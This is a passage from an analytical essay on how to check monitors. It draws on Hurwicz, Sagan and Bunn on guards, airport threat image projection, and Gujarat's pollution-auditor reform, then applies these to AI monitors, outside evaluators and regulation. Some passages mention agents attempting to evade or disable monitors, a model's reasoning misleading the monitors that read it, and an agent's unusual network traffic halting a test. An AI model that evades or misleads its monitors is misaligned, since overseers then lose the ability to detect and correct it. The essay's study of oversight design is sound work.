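In several of these cases, monitoring had stopped working properly well before the accident. Metro's controllers received too many alarms to take each one seriously, and Uber's supervisors rarely watched the videos of their operators. Assigning somebody to check each monitor would create an endless chain, because each checker could also become careless and need checking.

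### Where the chain can stop

The economist Leonid Hurwicz discussed this problem in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He begins with the Roman poet Juvenal, who suggested that a husband gains nothing by having his wife guarded, because he cannot trust the guards. If a second level of guardians watches the first, someone has to watch the second, and the number of guardians is limited.

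Hurwicz considered this too pessimistic, because people keep many rules fairly well in practice. He describes several ways for the chain to end:

- A physical device does the enforcing. Some car parks have spikes that slash the tyres of anyone who leaves by the wrong exit.
- Some people are honest and have enough power or standing to discipline others. Hurwicz calls them "intervenors" and thinks they are rare but real.
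- The people whom the rules protect can punish the supervisors. Voters can dismiss an elected official who tolerates corrupt inspectors.
- Ambition can replace honesty. In one agency, staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials set up a sting operation. It advanced those officials' careers and protected them from blame.
- The guards can form a circle. Guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3.

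Hurwicz acknowledges that the circle works only if being watched makes a guard behave honestly. Three guards who all like to sleep on duty have no reason to report one another.

Hurwicz was mainly concerned with guardians who are corrupt or lazy. Rewards and penalties can make such people watch more carefully and report what they see. But many of the monitors in these cases were honest and still missed the danger. Metro's controllers, for example, could not have been motivated by a bonus to see a train that was missing from their screens.

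There are four practical ways to check monitors without endlessly adding more monitors to watch them. Monitors can review one another's work, and someone can test them on problems with known answers. An outsider can impose consequences when they fail, and someone other than the organisation they monitor can appoint them.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's reasoning models behaved as well as its own or better, while two general-purpose models showed some worrying behaviour, especially when users tried to misuse them. A competitor has the skill to run such tests and a motive to look for faults, but it may go easy on a rival that will soon be testing its models in return.

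### Why a third monitor adds little

Adding monitors greatly reduces the share of failures that go undetected, provided the monitors fail for unrelated reasons. If each monitor misses 10 per cent of failures, two independent monitors would both miss 1 per cent, and three would all miss 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that a fifth of each monitor's misses have a cause that affects every monitor, such as a faulty sensor that they all rely on. That shared cause lets through 2 per cent of failures however many monitors there are. Each monitor also misses a further 8 per cent for reasons of its own, so two monitors together miss:

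0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264

| Number of monitors | Missed if independent | Missed if a fifth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

Out of 10,000 failures, the second monitor catches 736 that the first missed. The third catches only 59 more, although it may cost as much.

Making the monitors less alike would help more. If only a tenth of the misses shared a cause, two monitors together would miss 0.01 + 0.09², or 1.81 per cent. Any number of the original monitors would still miss at least 2 per cent.

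### AI monitors for AI agents

AI companies increasingly use one AI model to monitor another, because agents produce far more text than people can read. If the two models come from the same developer and were trained on similar data, they may well have the same blind spots. Anthropic took this risk when it used Claude to search for misconduct by Claude.

Suppose a company's monitor misses 10 per cent of failures, and the company adds a second copy. If 80 per cent of the two copies' misses share a cause, together they still miss 0.08 + 0.02², or 8.04 per cent, which is only a small improvement. The company would do better to add a cruder program that misses 30 per cent of failures for unrelated reasons, since that pair would miss 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 per cent.

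Anthropic's tests suggest that a company could make two monitors less alike by showing one the model's reasoning and the other only its actions. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged far more of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, so the reasoning could mislead two monitors at once if both read it.

A monitor does not have to be an AI model to be useful. The UK AI Security Institute stopped its July tests after an ordinary security system flagged unusual network traffic. That system did not have to judge the agent's intent, so the agent could not have used a persuasive explanation to make it give the wrong result.

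### When responsibility is shared

People who monitor together can also influence one another. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned against the popular response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, which was to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, sets out Sagan's three reasons:

- Each new guard might secretly work for the attackers, and one such guard could defeat all the others. This is a common-cause failure.
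- Guards may put in less effort because they expect their colleagues to do the job. Sagan calls this "social shirking".
- Managers who feel safer may take greater risks.

The design researcher Don Norman offers a possible example of shirking in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). More than 100 people had reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, but it crashed, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, but he has no direct evidence. A shared cause, such as all the reviewers working from the same drawings, would explain the missed error equally well.

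The effect of shirking depends on how much each additional guard reduces the others' effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examines Sagan's illustration, in which a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn then changes one assumption, so that each additional guard leaves the others with 85 per cent of their previous effectiveness. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

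| Guards | Each addition takes off 15 points | Each addition leaves 85 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |

A site should stop at two guards if Sagan's assumption is right. Under Bunn's assumption, adding guards improves security until about the fifth and reduces it only a little after that. Bunn found that if each added guard makes the others only 5 per cent less effective, overall effectiveness soon reaches almost 100 per cent and stays there.

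Bunn also gives reasons why extra guards might make each one more effective. Some guards at American nuclear plants had said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and they might stay if they had more colleagues. A larger force can also make it possible to require two people for any critical task, which makes it harder for a traitor to act alone. Nobody had published data on how strong any of these effects were.

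Ghaffarzadegan's computer simulation supported Sagan's arguments about traitors and shirking. It did not show that overconfidence alone made security worse, though overconfidence did leave the site more exposed to traitors. Because the simulation builds in Sagan's assumptions, it can test whether his argument is consistent but not whether real guards behave as he assumes.

### Experiments with a second person

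Experiments provide better evidence of shirking. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), volunteers did several tasks at once, including checking an automated process for failures. Some worked alone, and others had a partner checking the same process. The researcher told some of those with partners that only the team's performance would count, while the others expected feedback on their own performance.

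People in pairs monitored less carefully when only the team's result counted, which could cancel out the benefit of having a second person. When they expected individual feedback, they monitored about as well as people working alone, so the pair caught more failures than one person.

Companies that require a second approval can easily remedy this by recording what each reviewer caught and missed, and telling that reviewer. Recording only that two people approved a change is closer to the condition in which the second person added little.

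People may relax in the same way when their partner is a machine. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which Dietlind Cymek and colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Students who worked after a robot had checked the boards seemed to keep searching the pictures but to pay less attention to what they saw. A log of their movements would not have shown any drop in attention. The same could happen to a developer who reviews code after an AI reviewer has approved it.

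### Tests with known answers

Supervisors can give a monitor individual feedback only if they know what the monitor missed, and real failures may be too rare to score performance. An airport screener could work for a whole career without seeing a bomb. If she never reports one, her supervisors cannot tell whether she is doing the job well or not paying attention.

Airports test their X-ray screeners with software known as *threat image projection*, which occasionally inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the image of an ordinary bag. Whether the screener flags the bag or lets it through, she then sees a message that the picture was planted, and the software records a success or a miss. Supervisors can use these records to calculate her detection rate. If she catches 180 of 200 planted images, her rate is 90 per cent, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. With only 20 images,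 the margin at the same rate would be about 13 points.

Planted images also give the screener something to find, which should reduce the boredom that Bainbridge described. Her objection to making machines fail on purpose is weaker here, because the X-ray machine keeps working and the screener learns straight away that the threat was not real.

A screener's score for detecting planted images of threats covers only the kinds of threat that somebody thought to plant. Screeners may also learn to recognise the fakes by flaws in the images. A screener who stopped every bag would have a perfect detection rate, so supervisors have to count false alarms as well as detections.

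Bunn proposed a similar way to test the argument about guards. American nuclear sites already staged mock attacks with weapons like those used in laser tag, and regulators could compare how forces of different sizes performed. But the guards knew when an exercise was under way. Guards who shirk on an ordinary night will probably not do so during a test, so these exercises would underestimate the problem.

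AI companies can test their monitors by inserting transcripts of known misconduct among ordinary ones. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that in October 2026, OpenAI described testing its monitors against recorded and simulated incidents, including agents' attempts to evade or disable the monitors. These tests provide some evidence that the monitors work, but OpenAI both built the monitors and chose the tests. The evidence would be stronger if an outside evaluator planted incidents without telling the monitoring team.

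Planted incidents can reveal gaps in a search as well as weaknesses in a monitor. If someone had planted a few marked transcripts everywhere Anthropic stored test records, its July 2026 search would probably have missed some of them, which would have shown that the search was incomplete.

The same tests can measure how much two monitors' misses overlap. Suppose each monitor misses 100 of 1,000 planted incidents. If they fail independently, about ten incidents should escape both. If 26 escape both, the pair is performing like the monitors in the first example, where a fifth of the misses share a cause.

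### Changing who pays the auditor

A monitor that passes every test can still hide what it finds. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a large experiment on whether auditors would be more honest if they had a different employer. The researchers worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

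Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. No auditor could stay with a plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw an auditor's licence for false reports. Yet plants could often buy an audit for less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors did not take them.

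The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund. It averaged 45,000 rupees, compared with about 24,000 under the old system, and was enough to cover the work.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings. The auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
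4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 per cent of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, and auditors reported a suspicious number of results just below that limit. False reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent in the plants with the new system.

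Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at plants under the new system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they could not say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered.

The plants also polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the research network the four economists belong to, reports that emissions fell by 28 per cent. Almost all of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

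The regulator's penalties probably explain this. The regulator imposed its most severe measures, such as cutting off electricity, in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest audit gave a plant a strong reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on it.

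In Gujarat, a one-in-five chance that a college would visit and repeat the readings was enough to change the auditors' behaviour, even though nobody checked the colleges. The colleges had no clients to please because they never audited these plants themselves. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might weaken over a longer period if the colleges began to collude with the auditors.

In 2015 Gujarat extended the random assignment of auditors to the whole state. Software now chooses each plant's auditor without input from the regulator's staff or the auditors, and the plant pays a fixed price.

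### How AI companies would choose their monitors

AI companies mostly test their own models or choose the outsiders who test them. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who would work inside the company, and OpenAI soon made a similar commitment. Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch training and talk to staff (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

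On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that they pledged to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord left open how to fund the evaluators, how much access to give them and who they should report to, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

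The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. If the documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and can impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

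| | Gujarat's audits since 2015 | Embedded evaluators | White House accord | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the monitor? | Software, at random | The AI company | The AI company | The Commission |
| Who pays? | The plant, at a fixed price | Anthropic pays its first evaluator; some nonprofits may use their own funds | Not settled | The Commission, for experts it appoints |
| What can the monitor inspect? | Manufacturing, pollution and safety measures | At Anthropic, roughly what an employee can see | Not settled | Documents and the model, including its source code |
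| Who sees the findings? | The plant and the regulator | The company; terms for publication are in dispute | Not settled | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
| Who can order a stop? | The regulator | The company | The company | The Commission, for models on the European market |

Embedded evaluators can watch a company's work from day to day, so they should see more than the Commission normally would, but they cannot order the company to stop. The Commission can give orders, but the Act generally does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear whether the Commission could have stopped OpenAI's July test. The most active agents in that test ran on an experimental model that the company did not plan to release.

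The 2025 version of California's bill SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary and would help developers defend themselves against some lawsuits. If several organisations offered certificates, a developer could choose the most lenient, as the plants in Gujarat could under the old system. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

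### The fight over publication

When nobody outside a company can order it to stop, the main pressure on it comes from customers, investors and legislators, who can respond to a bad report only if they see it. The evaluators' right to publish therefore matters more under a voluntary system than under a regulator with legal powers.

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. By 8 October, talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

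Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports but would remove confidential information. It said evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts.

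The distinction is understandable, since a new evaluator may misunderstand how Anthropic's systems work. But an evaluator who needs approval now and hopes to work without it later has a reason to make the first reports inoffensive.

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account and said it remained committed to bringing in outside assessors (CNBC). Whoever is right, a company that wants its evaluators to find problems needs to tell staff clearly what they may share.

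### Cost, secrecy, capture and scarce experts

Serious checking costs money, and most evaluators are small nonprofits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in a CNBC interview, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?" Under Gujarat's reform, auditors received a fixed fee that did not depend on the result. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI, but companies could pay a fixed charge into a common fund, and an outside body could hire the evaluators.

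Companies also reasonably fear that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, the measures under discussion include having employees observe the evaluators and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at the same time. But staff may be less frank with an evaluator while a colleague is listening, and a company's secrets may be the facts an outsider needs to judge a risk. A safer compromise would be to let evaluators give the full findings to a regulator and publish a version with the secrets removed, along with a list of what they could not examine.

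An evaluator can also become too close to the company it is checking, which researchers call *capture*. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying it directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess (Tom's Guide). These ties do not prove that Accenture will be lenient, just as not every authorised representative working for Boeing ignored problems. But Gujarat's old rules show that written limits may not be enough. Anthropic could reduce the doubt by having someone else repeat a randomly chosen part of Accenture's work.

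The shortage of experts is harder to overcome. Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because the state had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and even they cannot be sure what their results mean. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from a test beyond the specific settings in which researchers ran it. The six companies that signed the accord would need six teams if each wanted its own embedded evaluator. Sharing teams would require fewer experts, but one mistake could then affect several companies, as happened with Irregular.

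Some of the most useful checks do not require rare skills. Any technician can check that a test environment is offline. Once an expert has chosen which incidents to plant, someone else can insert them and count how many the monitor catches. Repeating a random fifth of an evaluator's work also takes far less effort than repeating all of it.
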